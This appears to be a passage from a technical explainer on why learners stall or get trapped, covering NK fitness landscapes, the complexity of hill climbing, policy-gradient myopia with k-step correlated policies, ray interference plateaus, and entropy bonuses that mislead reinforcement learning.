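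A landscape with K = N − 1 has 2^N/(N + 1) peaks on average. For N = 10, that is about 93 peaks among 1,024 strings. Between the extremes, the number of peaks tends to rise with K. *Novelty Search Promotes Antigenic Diversity in Microbial Pathogens* describes a landscape with N = 10, K = 2 and eight peaks. In the same experiments, populations selected for fitness did well on the smoother landscapes and considerably worse on the more rugged ones.

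The number of peaks is still a poor guide to whether a climber can reach a good one. Srivastava and colleagues report that if K stays fixed while N grows, the chance that any uphill route connects two distant strings falls to zero. This happens because when each bit interacts with only a few others, some pairs of bits show reciprocal sign epistasis regardless of the rest of the string, so changing a third bit can't open a detour. On the far more rugged landscapes with K = N − 1, high peaks usually have uphill routes from distant, poor strings. Dense interactions create more peaks but also more ways around each obstacle, although a climber won't necessarily take them.

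### When any peak is hard to find

A climber may stop at a poor peak, but it may also fail to reach any peak in a reasonable time. Computer scientists study this second difficulty through a class of problems called PLS, for polynomial local search. A problem is in PLS if there are fast procedures for producing a starting solution, computing a solution's score, and either returning a better solution or reporting that the current one is a local optimum. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Solving the problem means finding any local optimum, however poor. Each step is fast, but the number of steps may be enormous.

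Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, proved that finding a local peak is PLS-complete for NK landscapes with K of 2 or more. This means that a fast method for finding one would yield a fast method for every problem in the class PLS, and most researchers believe that no such method exists. For K of 0 or 1, a known method finds even the highest peak in polynomial time.

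The proof translates weighted 2SAT, a problem already known to be PLS-complete, into an NK landscape. In weighted 2SAT, each clause specifies target values for two bits and adds a fixed amount to the score if at least one bit matches its target. Kaznatcheev adds a new bit for every clause. This bit contributes the clause's score to the fitness, plus 1 if the bit itself is set to 1. Each contribution therefore depends on one bit and two others, so K = 2 is enough. Setting a new bit to 1 always raises fitness by 1, so at any local peak all the new bits are 1 and the original bits form a local optimum of the 2SAT problem.

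If the common belief about PLS is right, no efficient method can find a local peak on all these landscapes, even if it accepts losses, combines solutions or doesn't climb at all. Kaznatcheev's result for climbers that flip one bit at a time doesn't depend on that belief. Some landscapes with K = 2 have starting points from which every uphill route to a peak takes at least 2^(cN) steps, where c is a positive constant.

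Both results concern the worst landscapes the NK model can produce. They do not show that a landscape with randomly drawn contributions is usually this hard.

### A single peak and a very long climb

Even a landscape with one peak and no reciprocal sign epistasis can take exponentially long to climb. *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Strimbu, 2019) restates a construction by Kaznatcheev for a climber that always takes the steepest available step.

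Start with a landscape on which this climber needs k steps to get from the string of all zeros to the peak. Then add two bits:

1. While both new bits are 0, the scores are those of the old landscape. Setting one new bit gains less than the best old move, so the climber ignores the new bits until it reaches the old peak.
2. At the old peak, the only improvements left are to set the new bits. This takes two steps.
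3. Once both are set, every score is higher than any before, and the old landscape is mirrored so that its start and its peak have changed places. The climber has to make the same k flips again, which return all the old bits to 0.

The climb now takes k + 2 + k = 2(k + 1) steps. Applied to a two-bit landscape with scores of 2, 3, 4 and 6, the construction gives:

| Last two bits | First two bits 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
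|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 01 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 11 | 16 | 14 | 13 | 12 |

On the original two bits, the climber goes from 00 to 10 to 11. On four bits, it takes six steps, from 0000 through 1000, 1100, 1110, 1111 and 0111 to the peak at 0011. It could have reached the peak in two uphill steps through 0010, but it misses that route because moving to 0010 gives a gain of 1, while moving to 1000 gives a gain of 2. A preference for steep gains helped on the Balance function, but here it lengthens the climb.

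Repeating the construction gives climbs of 14 steps on six bits, 30 on eight, and in general 2^(n+1) − 2 on 2n bits. On 100 bits the climb takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ steps, and the peak is still two flips from the start.

Strimbu simulated a population of 200 on the 20-bit version, where the steepest climb has 2,046 steps. Mutations were random and fitter strings only left more offspring, so the population did not always follow the steepest step. In a typical run, its average distance from the peak grew from two flips to about eight, and it first reached the peak after about 2,900 rounds. On a landscape without epistasis, where the peak was 20 flips from the start, populations of the same size reached the peak in about 750 rounds.

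Choosing uphill steps at random can also be very slow, even on some landscapes without reciprocal sign epistasis. Kaznatcheev shows this by adapting a theorem about the simplex algorithm, a standard optimisation method. From a random start on n bits, the climb almost always takes at least e^(cn^(1/3)) steps for some positive constant c, which grows faster than any power of n. Yet every string on these landscapes has an uphill route to the peak that flips only the bits that differ from it, once each.

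### Climbs with no short route

Both of these constructions have a short uphill route that the climber's rule misses. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (Kaznatcheev and Volgering, 2026) describes a landscape with sparse interactions and no short uphill route. A landscape without reciprocal sign epistasis always has a short route, so this landscape must contain some.

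They measure sparseness by the pathwidth of the constraint graph, a network in which each point is a bit and links join bits that interact. Finding the pathwidth means arranging the bits in a sequence of overlapping groups, so that every interaction falls inside some group and each bit appears only in consecutive groups. The pathwidth is one less than the size of the largest group, in the arrangement that keeps that group as small as possible. A pathwidth of three therefore means that groups of at most four bits are enough.

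The landscape is a chain of m blocks with eight bits each. From the string of all zeros, exactly one flip is uphill at every step, so all climbers that flip one bit at a time and accept only improvements must take the same route. The first block in the chain makes the rest of the chain run through its whole climb and then back again, and adds ten steps of its own. The length T therefore satisfies

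T(m) = 2T(m − 1) + 10, with T(1) = 10,

which gives T(m) = 10(2^m − 1). With 80 bits the climb has 10,230 steps, and with 400 bits about 10¹⁶.

A method that uses the list of interactions can solve the same problem easily. It works along the line of groups, recording the best total for each of the 16 or fewer settings of the current group's bits, and finds the highest peak in a time that grows only modestly with the number of bits. The difficulty comes from seeing only the scores of neighbouring strings. Kaznatcheev and Volgering conjecture that their result is close to the limit and that even simpler networks always allow at least one short climb. Every climb on d bits is already known to take at most d(d + 1)/2 steps when the bits interact only in pairs and the links form a tree.

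Learning can therefore be slow even on a landscape with no bad peaks. For example, a proof that training on final-answer reward has no traps would not show how long the training takes. A learner that runs out of time partway up a long climb has positive regret and may be using a crude heuristic, but it is not at a local optimum, and more training of the same kind would still improve it.

Srivastava and colleagues caution that nobody knows whether such landscapes are common in nature, or even occur there, and that the models greatly simplify evolution. The theorems also assume that a climber flips one bit at a time, which gradient training does not do.

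### Skills that pay only together

*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* describes how social scientists also use the NK model to represent problem solving, with each bit marking whether a solution includes some element. By analogy, the elements of a policy could be skills, some of which increase reward only once the policy has others, although a network's skills are less separate than bits because they share parameters.

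Suppose an agent can fetch a key and can try a locked door. Each costs 1 point of effort, and doing both earns 10. The four combinations are worth 0 for neither, −1 for either one alone and 8 for both, which is reciprocal sign epistasis. If the agent fetches the key with probability p and independently tries the door with probability q, its expected reward is

J = 10pq − p − q.

The slope of J with respect to p is 10q − 1, and the slope with respect to q is 10p − 1. If an agent uses each skill in 5% of episodes, both slopes are −0.5, so policy gradient training makes both skills rarer. Without the effort penalties, the slopes would be 10q and 10p. Training would then make both skills more common, but slowly at first, because each skill's slope is small while the other skill is rare.

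A curriculum can teach the missing skill by starting some episodes with the key already in the agent's hand. Trying the door is worth 9 points in those episodes, so training on them raises q. When the agent returns to the original task with q near 1, the slope for fetching the key is close to +9. The supplied key plays the same role as the third bit in the detour from 000 to 110, since it is present during the detour and gone at the end.

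## A two-state problem where the policy gradient looks one step ahead

The agent in the key-and-door example got trapped because it decided whether to try the door without regard to whether it had the key. If it had a separate probability of trying the door when it had the key, training would raise that probability, because each such attempt would gain 9 points. Once the probability exceeded one in nine, fetching the key would also raise the agent's expected score. Policies that can respond separately to each situation are much less prone to local optima.

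### When policy gradients reach the best policy

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves a convergence result for "tabular" policies, which have a separate parameter for every action in every state. If the learner follows exact gradients in small enough steps, and every state has some chance of being the starting state, the policy's return converges to the best possible return from every state. The theorem doesn't bound how long this takes, and convergence can be very slow.

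The varied starting states matter because a learner gets no gradient from states it never visits. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of states whose only reward is at the far end. If the agent always starts at the near end and picks the right action less than a quarter of the time, even the exact gradient is smaller than 10⁻¹¹⁹ on a chain of about a thousand states.

Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, explain the guarantee in a way that also covers some policies with far fewer parameters. Their explanation uses policy improvement, which picks the action in each state that would be best if the current policy chose every action afterwards. If the learner can always represent the improved policy, the starting states are varied, and the one-step problem is well behaved, then gradient training has no suboptimal points where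 it can stop. Tabular policies can always represent the improved policy. So can linear policies in control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, although they are a tiny fraction of all policies.

A restricted policy class, a limited set of policies from which the learner must choose, may fail the condition even if it contains the optimal policy. Bhandari and Russo show this with a two-state problem. DeWeese and Qu (2026) use the same problem in *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* to explain the failure and test a remedy.

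### A trap with one parameter

An agent is on the left or on the right, and at each step it chooses where to be next. Changing sides costs 2, staying on the left costs 1, and staying on the right is free. The discount factor is 0.8, and 60% of episodes start on the left. The agent can't tell which side it is on, so its policy has a single parameter θ, the probability of choosing right. Costs are negative rewards, so the training objective is to minimize the expected discounted cost J.

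Under the always-left policy, an episode that starts on the left costs 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, and one that starts on the right costs 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 6. The average is 5.4. Always choosing right costs 2 from the left and nothing from the right, an average of 1.2. The always-left policy therefore has a regret of 4.2.

To find the slope at always-left, change one action and then return to the old policy. From the left, one step right costs 2 and leaves the agent on the right, where always-left costs 6. The total is 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8, against 5 for staying. From the right, staying one extra step brings the cost down from 6 to 4.8. The change is therefore bad on the left and good on the right, but an always-left agent is on the right only at the start of some episodes. Its discounted number of visits is 4.6 to the left and 0.4 to the right, so the slope of J is

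4.6 × 1.8 − 0.4 × 1.2 = 7.8.

Raising θ from zero raises the cost, and the policy gradient pushes θ back down. The whole curve is

J(θ) = 5.4 + 7.8θ − 12θ².

The cost rises to about 6.67 at θ = 0.325 and then falls to 1.2 at θ = 1. A learner that starts below 0.325 ends at the always-left policy, while one that starts at 0.5 finds the best policy. As on the two-peaked landscape, a strong enough entropy bonus would push the first learner past 0.325. Changing where episodes start would not do this, because the slope at θ = 0 would still be 6 even if every episode began on the right.

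An agent that can see which side it is on has two separate choices to learn. The four deterministic policies have these average costs:

| | Returns left from the right | Stays on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Stays on the left | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| Moves right from the left | 10.0 | 1.2 |

This is sign epistasis, because learning to move right helps only an agent that stays there. Learning to stay on the right always helps, so a learner with two parameters can start with that and take the good route, from 5.4 to 3.0 to 1.2. Once its probability of staying on the right passes 0.75, moving right from the left helps too. The learner with one parameter has to change both choices together, and near always-left the harm from moving right outweighs the benefit from staying there. In Bhandari and Russo's terms, the improved version of always-left is "stay where you are", which an agent can't do without seeing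 its position.

If every episode started on the left, even the agent with two parameters could get stuck. An always-left policy would never visit the right, so training would not change what the agent does there.

### Why the gradient misses persistence

The policy gradient accounts for distant consequences, so the figure of 6.8 includes everything that happens after the step to the right. But it is myopic about behaviour, because it evaluates each changed action as if the agent returned to its old policy immediately afterwards.

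DeWeese and Qu trace this to the randomised policy, under which the agent decides independently at each step whether to go right. When θ is small, a run with m steps to the right therefore has a probability of order θᵐ. The slope at zero keeps only terms proportional to θ, so every plan that needs two or more steps to the right drops out, however good it is.

The arithmetic is simple in this problem because, after the first step, each cost depends only on the last two choices. Two lefts cost 1, two rights cost nothing, and a mixed pair costs 2. The average cost of a step is therefore

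(1 − θ)² + 4θ(1 − θ) = 1 + 2θ − 3θ².

The term 2θ comes from isolated trips to the right, each of which incurs the penalty for changing sides twice. The reduction of 3θ² comes from staying on the right. At θ = 0.01, the trips add 0.02 per step and staying subtracts 0.0003.

Jump functions have fitness valleys for a similar reason, because improving requires several mutations at once and each alone does harm. In the two-state problem, the changes that must occur together are actions at successive steps, all controlled by a single parameter. Another difference is that the (1+1) EA keeps a lucky jump as soon as it happens. A policy gradient learner may sample a long stay on the right with a good return and make those actions more likely, but at small θ it samples far more short trips with poor returns, and their effect is larger on average.

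### Committing to a policy for k steps

The remedy is to make the deviations happen together. DeWeese and Qu treat a randomised policy as a probability distribution over deterministic policies and call it a correlated policy. In the two-state problem, the agent draws "always right" with probability θ and "always left" otherwise, then follows that policy for k steps before drawing again. With k = 1, this is the ordinary randomised policy.

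The k-step policy gradient is the gradient of the expected cost under this procedure. It raises the probability of deterministic policies that do well when the agent follows them for k steps and then returns to its current behaviour. Following always-right for k steps and then always-left costs 2 + 6 × 0.8ᵏ from the left state and 6 × 0.8ᵏ from the right state.

| k | Cost from the left (5 for always-left) | Cost from the right (6 for always-left) | Slope of J at θ = 0 |
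|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.80 | 4.80 | +7.80 |
| 2 | 5.84 | 3.84 | +1.13 |
| 3 | 5.07 | 3.07 | −1.05 |
| 4 | 4.46 | 2.46 | −2.12 |

If we count only starts from the left, persistence helps once k reaches 4. But the slope averages over both sides, so the trap disappears at k = 3, where a large gain on the right outweighs a small loss on the left. Setting k = 2 helps somewhat by moving the top of the hump from θ = 0.325 to about 0.11.

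Varying k changes the learner's cost landscape for mixtures of always-left and always-right, but not the costs of those two policies. As k grows, the curve approaches a straight line from 5.4 down to 1.2.

DeWeese and Qu also tested the idea on problems with other obstacles. In one, two agents each hold a 0 or a 1 and can see only their own number. They earn 3 points per step if both choose 0 and 10 if both choose 1, and lose 5 for each agent that changes its number. Always choosing 0 is a local optimum worth 24.2, while always choosing 1 is worth 95.8. Moving toward the better policy becomes attractive at k = 3. The agents can start with any combination of numbers, so the trap comes from their inability to see each other's numbers.

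In another problem, a single agent sees everything but always starts in the middle of a row of seven cells. It earns 1 point per step at the left end and 20 at the right end, but loses 3 in each of the two cells before the right end. Always going left is again a local optimum. Going right for one step before turning back scores 4.1 points lower than always going left, going right for two steps scores 9.8 lower, and going right for three scores 2.3 higher. Because a slightly longer commitment can make the better route seem worse, it is hard to find a suitable k by raising it gradually.

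### What the guarantee costs

DeWeese and Qu prove that wherever the k-step gradient lets the learner stop, the deterministic policies it draws are on average nearly as good as the best one available. The gap in cost is at most

8γᵏg/(1 − γ),

where g is the largest possible size of a one-step cost. The gap shrinks exponentially in k. With exact gradients and a smooth objective, T updates add an error of order 1/T.

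For the two-state problem, the bound is 80 × 0.8ᵏ. The worse of the two deterministic policies has a regret of only 4.2, so the bound doesn't rule it out until k = 14, although the trap is gone at k = 3. Guaranteeing a gap below 0.1 takes k = 30. With a discount factor of 0.99 and costs of at most 1, guaranteeing a gap below 1 takes more than 660 steps. With that many steps, the method nearly amounts to running each policy to the end and comparing the totals.

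With long commitments, the learner also needs more steps to collect the same number of choices. A run of 1,000 steps contains 1,000 separate choices when k = 1 but only 50 when k = 20. DeWeese and Qu suggest running a policy for k steps and using an estimated value for the rest. One such run per policy and starting state is enough if the environment is deterministic; otherwise the learner has to average over several.

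The number of policies is a bigger difficulty, because the proof assumes that training can assign any probability to any permitted deterministic policy. With ten distinguishable observations and four actions, there are about a million such policies. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (Vlassis, Littman and Barber, 2011) explains that when the agent observes nothing, as in the two-state problem, one can find the best deterministic policy by trying each action in turn. But when the agent acts on its latest observation, deciding whether any deterministic policy reaches a target level of performance is NP-complete, so a method that is fast on all such problems probably doesn't exist. The 1/T rate doesn't contradict this, because T counts updates, not the computation within each one.

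The guarantee also compares the learner only with deterministic policies, and a random policy may be far better when an agent can't tell states apart. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, by Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, gives an example in which the agent in effect gains a point when it switches actions and loses one when it repeats them. With a discount factor of 0.8, the best deterministic policy is worth −3, while choosing by a fair coin flip is worth 0. If the agent picks the first action with probability p, its average reward per step after the first is 4p(1 − p) − 1, so the ordinary policy gradient leads to choosing by a fair coin flip. Choosing independently at each step helps in this problem, and a large k would remove that advantage.

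### Which neural policies are restricted

Agarwal and colleagues classify neural policies as restricted because a given network may be unable to represent the optimal policy. The trap described here depends more on whether training can change the network's action in one situation without also changing it in another.

The network may lack the information it needs to tell states apart. For example, a robot whose camera misses part of the scene has to treat some different states alike. Memory can sometimes solve this. In the two-state problem, an agent that remembered its previous action would know which state it was in from the second step onwards.

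A network can also receive the information and fail to use it. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) examines this in PPO, a widely used policy gradient method. As the network's internal representation collapses, different states produce increasingly similar internal signals, and an update meant for one state changes the policy in others. This effect matters mainly near the collapse. It suggests how a network could become restricted during training, but it is not evidence that the two-state trap follows.

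Restriction alone doesn't create a trap either. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) proves that with linear features, policy gradients can reach the best action even when the features cannot represent the rewards exactly. The natural policy gradient, a common variant, reaches it whenever the closest representable rewards still rank the best action first. This result concerns choices between actions with fixed rewards, so it does not rule out myopia over several steps.

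Poor results under partial observation can also come from errors in the critic, the learner's estimate of future costs. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) analyses a control problem with a hidden variable, where the best policy without memory has a cost only 10.4% above that of an ideal controller. The learner's expected updates settle at a policy whose cost is 35% higher than that of the best one without memory. The true gradient would have led to the right policy, but the critic attributes effects of the hidden variable to the visible one. Using more steps of real experience before relying on the critic fixes the problem, while adding memory didn't help in Gözel's experiments. An improvement from longer lookahead therefore doesn't by itself show that the policy gradient was myopic, as it is in the two-state problem, where even a perfect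 critic leaves the learner stuck.

DeWeese and Qu tested their method only on small problems, with at most 15 states. For larger problems, they propose representing distributions over policies with diffusion models, a type of generative neural network, but they leave the experiments to future work. It is unknown whether k-step gradients would free large networks from traps of this kind, or how often large networks fall into them.

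Researchers have tested a related method, action chunking, on harder tasks. The agent commits to a short sequence of actions. *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025) reports that a simulated robot arm trained this way paused less and explored a wider range of positions early in training. *SEAR* (2026) combines chunks with returns measured over several horizons to learn from less data. These results support the idea that commitment improves exploration, but the k-step guarantee doesn't cover them because a chunk fixes its actions in advance, whereas a k-step policy can still react to what the agent observes.

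Evolution strategies take commitment further. They add random noise to a network's parameters, run each altered copy through whole episodes, and move the parameters towards the copies that scored best. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan et al., 2025) used them to fine-tune all the parameters of language models with billions of parameters, and found that they handled delayed rewards better than established reinforcement learning implementations. The noise still has to be large enough to carry a copy past nearby policies that score worse. If the parameter is θ in the two-state problem, a copy of the always-left policy does better than the original only when its θ exceeds 0.65.

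## A two-context bandit where learning stalls on a plateau

The learner in the two-state problem stopped at a poor local optimum because it could not tell its two states apart. A learner can also stall when it sees everything it needs, can represent the best policy, and has no poor local optimum to stop at. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) traced one such stall to two ordinary features of reinforcement learning, using a problem small enough to work through by hand.

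### Two skills and a shared bias

The problem is a contextual bandit, a task where every episode lasts one step. The agent sees context 1 or context 2 and picks action 1 or action 2. It earns 1 point if the numbers match and nothing otherwise. Let J₁ and J₂ be the probabilities of picking the right action in each context. These are the agent's two skills, and training maximises their sum, J, which is at most 2.

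The policy has three parameters. Two of them, θ₁ and θ₂, each affect a single context. The third is a bias b, which favours action 1 in both contexts:

J₁ = σ(θ₁ + b) and J₂ = σ(θ₂ − b),

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) turns any number into a probability. The slope of σ is σ(1 − σ), so the gradients with respect to (θ₁, θ₂, b) are

∇J₁ = J₁(1 − J₁) × (1, 0, 1)

∇J₂ = J₂(1 − J₂) × (0, 1, −1).

The two skills' gradients conflict only over the bias. The cosine of the angle between them is −1/(√2 × √2) = −1/2 for all parameter values. When the cosine is negative, a step along one skill's gradient harms the other skill, which Schaul and colleagues call interference.

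Training follows the sum of the two gradients. With very small steps, the skills change at the rates

dJ₁/dt = 2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂)

dJ₂/dt = 2J₂²(1 − J₂)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂).

In each equation, the positive term comes from the skill's own gradient and the negative term from the other skill's gradient.

Both rates are zero at the four corners, where each skill is either perfect or absent. Training moves away from (0, 0) and towards (1, 1). The corners (1, 0) and (0, 1) are saddle points, which attract the learner along some directions and repel it along others. At (1, 0) the agent is always right in context 1 and always wrong in context 2, so it picks action 1 in both contexts. This heuristic earns half of the possible reward.

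### How the weaker skill gets worse

Suppose training starts at J₁ = 0.5 and J₂ = 0.1. The rates are

dJ₁/dt = 2 × 0.25² − 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.1025

dJ₂/dt = 2 × 0.09² − 0.25 × 0.09 = −0.0063.

At first, skill 1 improves while skill 2 gets worse. If we follow the equations forward, J₂ falls to about 0.084 by the time J₁ reaches 0.81. The total rate of improvement drops from 0.096 to a low of 0.017, when J₁ is about 0.90 and J₂ about 0.10. At that point the agent picks action 1 about 90% of the time in either context. The rate then rises again, returning to 0.096 when J₂ reaches 0.5.

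This plateau is mild, but a weaker skill 2 would make it much flatter. Learning is slowest where J₁ + J₂ = 1, and the rate there is 2J₂²(1 − J₂)², which is about 0.0002 for J₂ = 0.01.

When both skills are poor, the weaker one declines if it is less than about half as good as the stronger one. Schaul and colleagues call the area where this happens a winner-take-all region, and they calculate that about 59% of starting directions near (0, 0) lie in one. They found that half of the learning paths starting at J = 0.2 hit a plateau flat enough to make learning ten times slower than necessary. In 20% of runs with sampled data, the rate of learning fell to 0.00001 or less, compared with a starting rate of 0.016 for a balanced learner with J₁ = J₂ = 0.1.

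The plateau depends on where the agent starts. A total of 0.2 means that the agent initially picks the wrong action 90% of the time on average, whereas an agent that starts by choosing each action with equal probability never meets a plateau. Schaul and colleagues concede that such a poor start is artificial with two actions. It is more plausible when an agent has many behaviours and only one suits each situation.

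### Removing either ingredient

Interference causes long plateaus only when the current policy also generates the training data. The agent then earns the reward in context 2 only as often as it picks action 2, so ∇J₂ contains the factor J₂. In supervised learning, where a teacher supplies the right action every time, the factor would be 1 − J₂ instead of J₂(1 − J₂), and the learning signal would be strongest when performance in context 2 was worst.

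The rates at J₁ = 0.5 and J₂ = 0.1 show the effect of removing each ingredient:

| Training data | Shared bias | Rate for skill 1 | Rate for skill 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's own actions | Yes | +0.1025 | −0.0063 |
| The policy's own actions | No | +0.0625 | +0.0081 |
| Random actions | Yes | +0.0125 | +0.0585 |
| Correct actions from a teacher | Yes | +0.0250 | +0.1170 |

Without the shared bias, the saddle points remain, but skill 1 no longer pulls skill 2 towards them. With random actions or a teacher, the gradients still conflict, but the weaker skill improves faster. In simulations by Schaul and colleagues, each of these changes eliminated the problem, as did training a separate network for each context. Mixing in just 10% random actions keeps the learning signal from vanishing when a skill is absent.

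The delays grow quickly with the number of skills. With eight contexts and eight actions, a typical run learned about three skills before its first plateau and then the rest one at a time, with each plateau exponentially longer than the last. Schaul and colleagues suggest two reasons. The skills learned last have been suppressed for longest, so they start from the lowest level. Also, an update that helps a new skill can damage the old ones, and repairing them undoes much of the update. Deeper or wider networks showed the same pattern.

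Schaul and colleagues suspected that the same process causes plateaus in video games such as Ms. Pac-Man, where collecting pellets and avoiding ghosts may interfere with each other. They did not test this. They also noted that some deep agents trained on many tasks show no visible plateaus.

### Later tests in language models

Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems meets both conditions. One network answers every problem, and with common training methods it learns nothing from a problem if all its sampled answers are wrong.

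In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested for ray interference by training a 4-billion-parameter model on one hard problem and one easy problem. An unrelated easy problem greatly slowed progress on the hard one. A related, equally easy problem slowed it much less, so shared training time alone doesn't explain the slowdown.

They also trained the model on 256 problems it had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. Afterwards, it solved 13.6% of them on a single attempt. Adding 256 easy problems to the training set reduced this to 8.2%, and adding about a thousand reduced it to 2.2%. Part of that drop may come from dilution, since hard problems make up only a fifth of the largest mixture. However, the easy problems improved the model's scores on standard competition problems.

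The remedy was to include the opening of a human-written solution in half of the hard training examples, so that the model earned some reward on hard problems from the start. Its success rate on hard problems without this help was 14.0%, even with a thousand easy problems in the training mixture.

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, measured interference more directly by tracking how updates on some problems changed the probability of correct solutions to others. This probability fell increasingly as training went on. On the Minerva benchmark, training a 7-billion-parameter model raised its single-attempt accuracy from 11.6% to 29.4%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 66.9% to 60.7%. When they trained only on problems where the model's most likely answer was wrong, and penalised it for forgetting its earlier solutions,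 single-attempt accuracy was 30.4% and the share solved within 256 attempts was 71.7%. Under ordinary training, the same model's 256-attempt share rose on one of the four benchmarks.

Training on single problems in sequence can also erase skills. *ReSI-Math* (2026) reports a case in which retraining a model on one problem raised its success on that problem from 11 of 16 attempts to all 16, but its success on a family of problems it had already mastered fell from 64 of 64 to 23.

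These results support the interference half of the theory more strongly than the half about long plateaus near saddle points. A flat learning curve can also have other causes. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose policies changed too much at each update, given how noisy the data were. These agents moved erratically around a local optimum, and keeping them closer to their earlier policies let them resume learning at once. Smaller steps would not help a learner near a saddle point, where progress is already slow. In a physics-based environment where agents with standard settings stalled before ten billion steps, running more than a million copies in parallel kept an agent improving for a trillion steps.

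To test whether interference causes the plateau, Schaul and colleagues propose training a separate network for each skill on the same data and checking whether the plateau disappears.

### Enormous delays with exact gradients

Learning can be extremely slow even without shared parameters or noise, in the tabular setting where Agarwal and colleagues guarantee eventual success. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed problems on which the wait is enormous. Their learner follows exact gradients, starts with equal probabilities for all actions, and is equally likely to begin an episode in any state. No state has more than three actions. Nevertheless, to bring the average regret down to 0.07, the learner needs at least

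(c₁/α) × S^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

updates, where S is the number of states, α is the step size, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which future rewards still count. The bound is doubly exponential in this horizon because the horizon appears in the exponent of an exponent.

In most states of the chain, the agent can leave for about half a point or continue towards the end, where the right choice earns nearly 1 point and the wrong choice loses nearly 1. The best policy always continues. But until the agent has learned to act well near the end, continuing is worth less than leaving, so training makes the agent continue less often in all the earlier states. A third action, which usually leaves but occasionally skips ahead, becomes attractive before continuing does and prolongs the decline in continuing.

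By the time continuing becomes the best action, its probability is tiny. The policy gradient for an action is proportional to its probability, so the recovery is very slow, and states further back can't learn until it is done. If one state takes T updates to learn, the state two places further back takes at least on the order of T^1.5. Starting from 1,000 updates and ignoring constants, each further step of two places takes about 32,000, then 5.6 million, then 13 billion updates.

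The natural policy gradient avoids this problem. For tabular policies, it cancels the factor for the action's probability, so a good action recovers quickly however rare it has become. With exact gradients, it needs on the order of 1/((1 − γ)²ε) updates to reach a regret of ε, regardless of the number of states. The bound by Li and colleagues therefore applies to one update rule on problems designed to be hard for it, and doesn't show that ordinary tasks cause such delays.

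### Reward surfaces of trained agents

Researchers can also measure part of a deep agent's landscape directly. Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) did this for 27 standard environments in *Cliff Diving*. They shifted the parameters of a network trained with PPO by various amounts along two random directions and plotted the average return of each altered network.

Reward surfaces in easy environments had broad, smooth peaks, while those in Atari games with sparse rewards were mostly flat or very noisy. A large region of zero reward surrounded the Private Eye agent, with a much higher peak far away. In Montezuma's Revenge, the standard deviation of the return averaged more than five times its mean, compared with about 16% of the mean in Pong. A learner on a flat or noisy surface may therefore get no signal, or one obscured by noise.

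Sullivan and colleagues then looked along the policy gradient and, in almost every environment, occasionally found cliffs, where the return held steady or rose for a short distance and then dropped sharply. To check that these were real, they briefly trained agents from 12 points near cliffs and 12 other points. A2C, an older policy gradient method, lost reward near cliffs under all eight settings and gained reward elsewhere under seven. In one setting, the changes were −7.0% and +4.4%. PPO's reward changed by at most 0.4% both near cliffs and elsewhere, so it avoided the drops but also made little progress in these short runs. Some settings were deliberately extreme, and the experiment does not show how often cliffs hurt a well-tuned agent.

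A network has a huge number of parameters, and these plots show only a slice along two random directions, so they can miss a route uphill. A peak in such a plot therefore doesn't prove there is a local optimum, and a flat slice doesn't show whether interference caused the stall.

### When an entropy bonus misleads

An entropy bonus can help a learner, as on the two-peaked landscape, but it also changes the objective, so the best policy with the bonus may be a bad one under the original objective. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows this with a two-step problem.

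The agent first picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state and a positive one to a bad state. It then picks another number in the same range. In the good state, a number within 0.1 of zero earns 1 point and any other number loses 20. In the bad state, every number loses 1 point. The best policy is to pick a negative number first and then a number within 0.1 of zero.

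If the bonus has a weight of 1, a choice spread evenly over an interval of width w earns an extra ln w. In the good state, the safe interval has a width of 0.2. Ignoring discounting, the two states are then worth

good state: 1 + ln 0.2 ≈ −0.61

bad state: −1 + ln 2 ≈ −0.31.

The bonus makes the bad state more attractive because the agent can act freely there without making things worse. Reducing the bonus's weight below about 0.87 would correct this. More exploration or longer training would not, because going to the bad state is better under the altered objective. In the experiment, soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular method that maximises reward plus entropy, learned to go to the bad state, while PPO learned to go to the good one.

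Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any task with continuous actions, adding suitable states can make the worst policy optimal under the entropy objective without changing which policy earns the most reward.

Zhang and colleagues also compared SAC and PPO on simulated control tasks. SAC did worse at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot, which all require precise actions at a few moments. It did better on three other tasks, including one where PPO got stuck behind a wall. The two methods differ in more than their treatment of entropy, so the comparison alone doesn't identify the cause. The researchers isolated it better by making SAC ignore the entropy bonus in states where the bonus strongly distorted the value estimates, which improved SAC's performance on the vehicle and quadrotor tasks.

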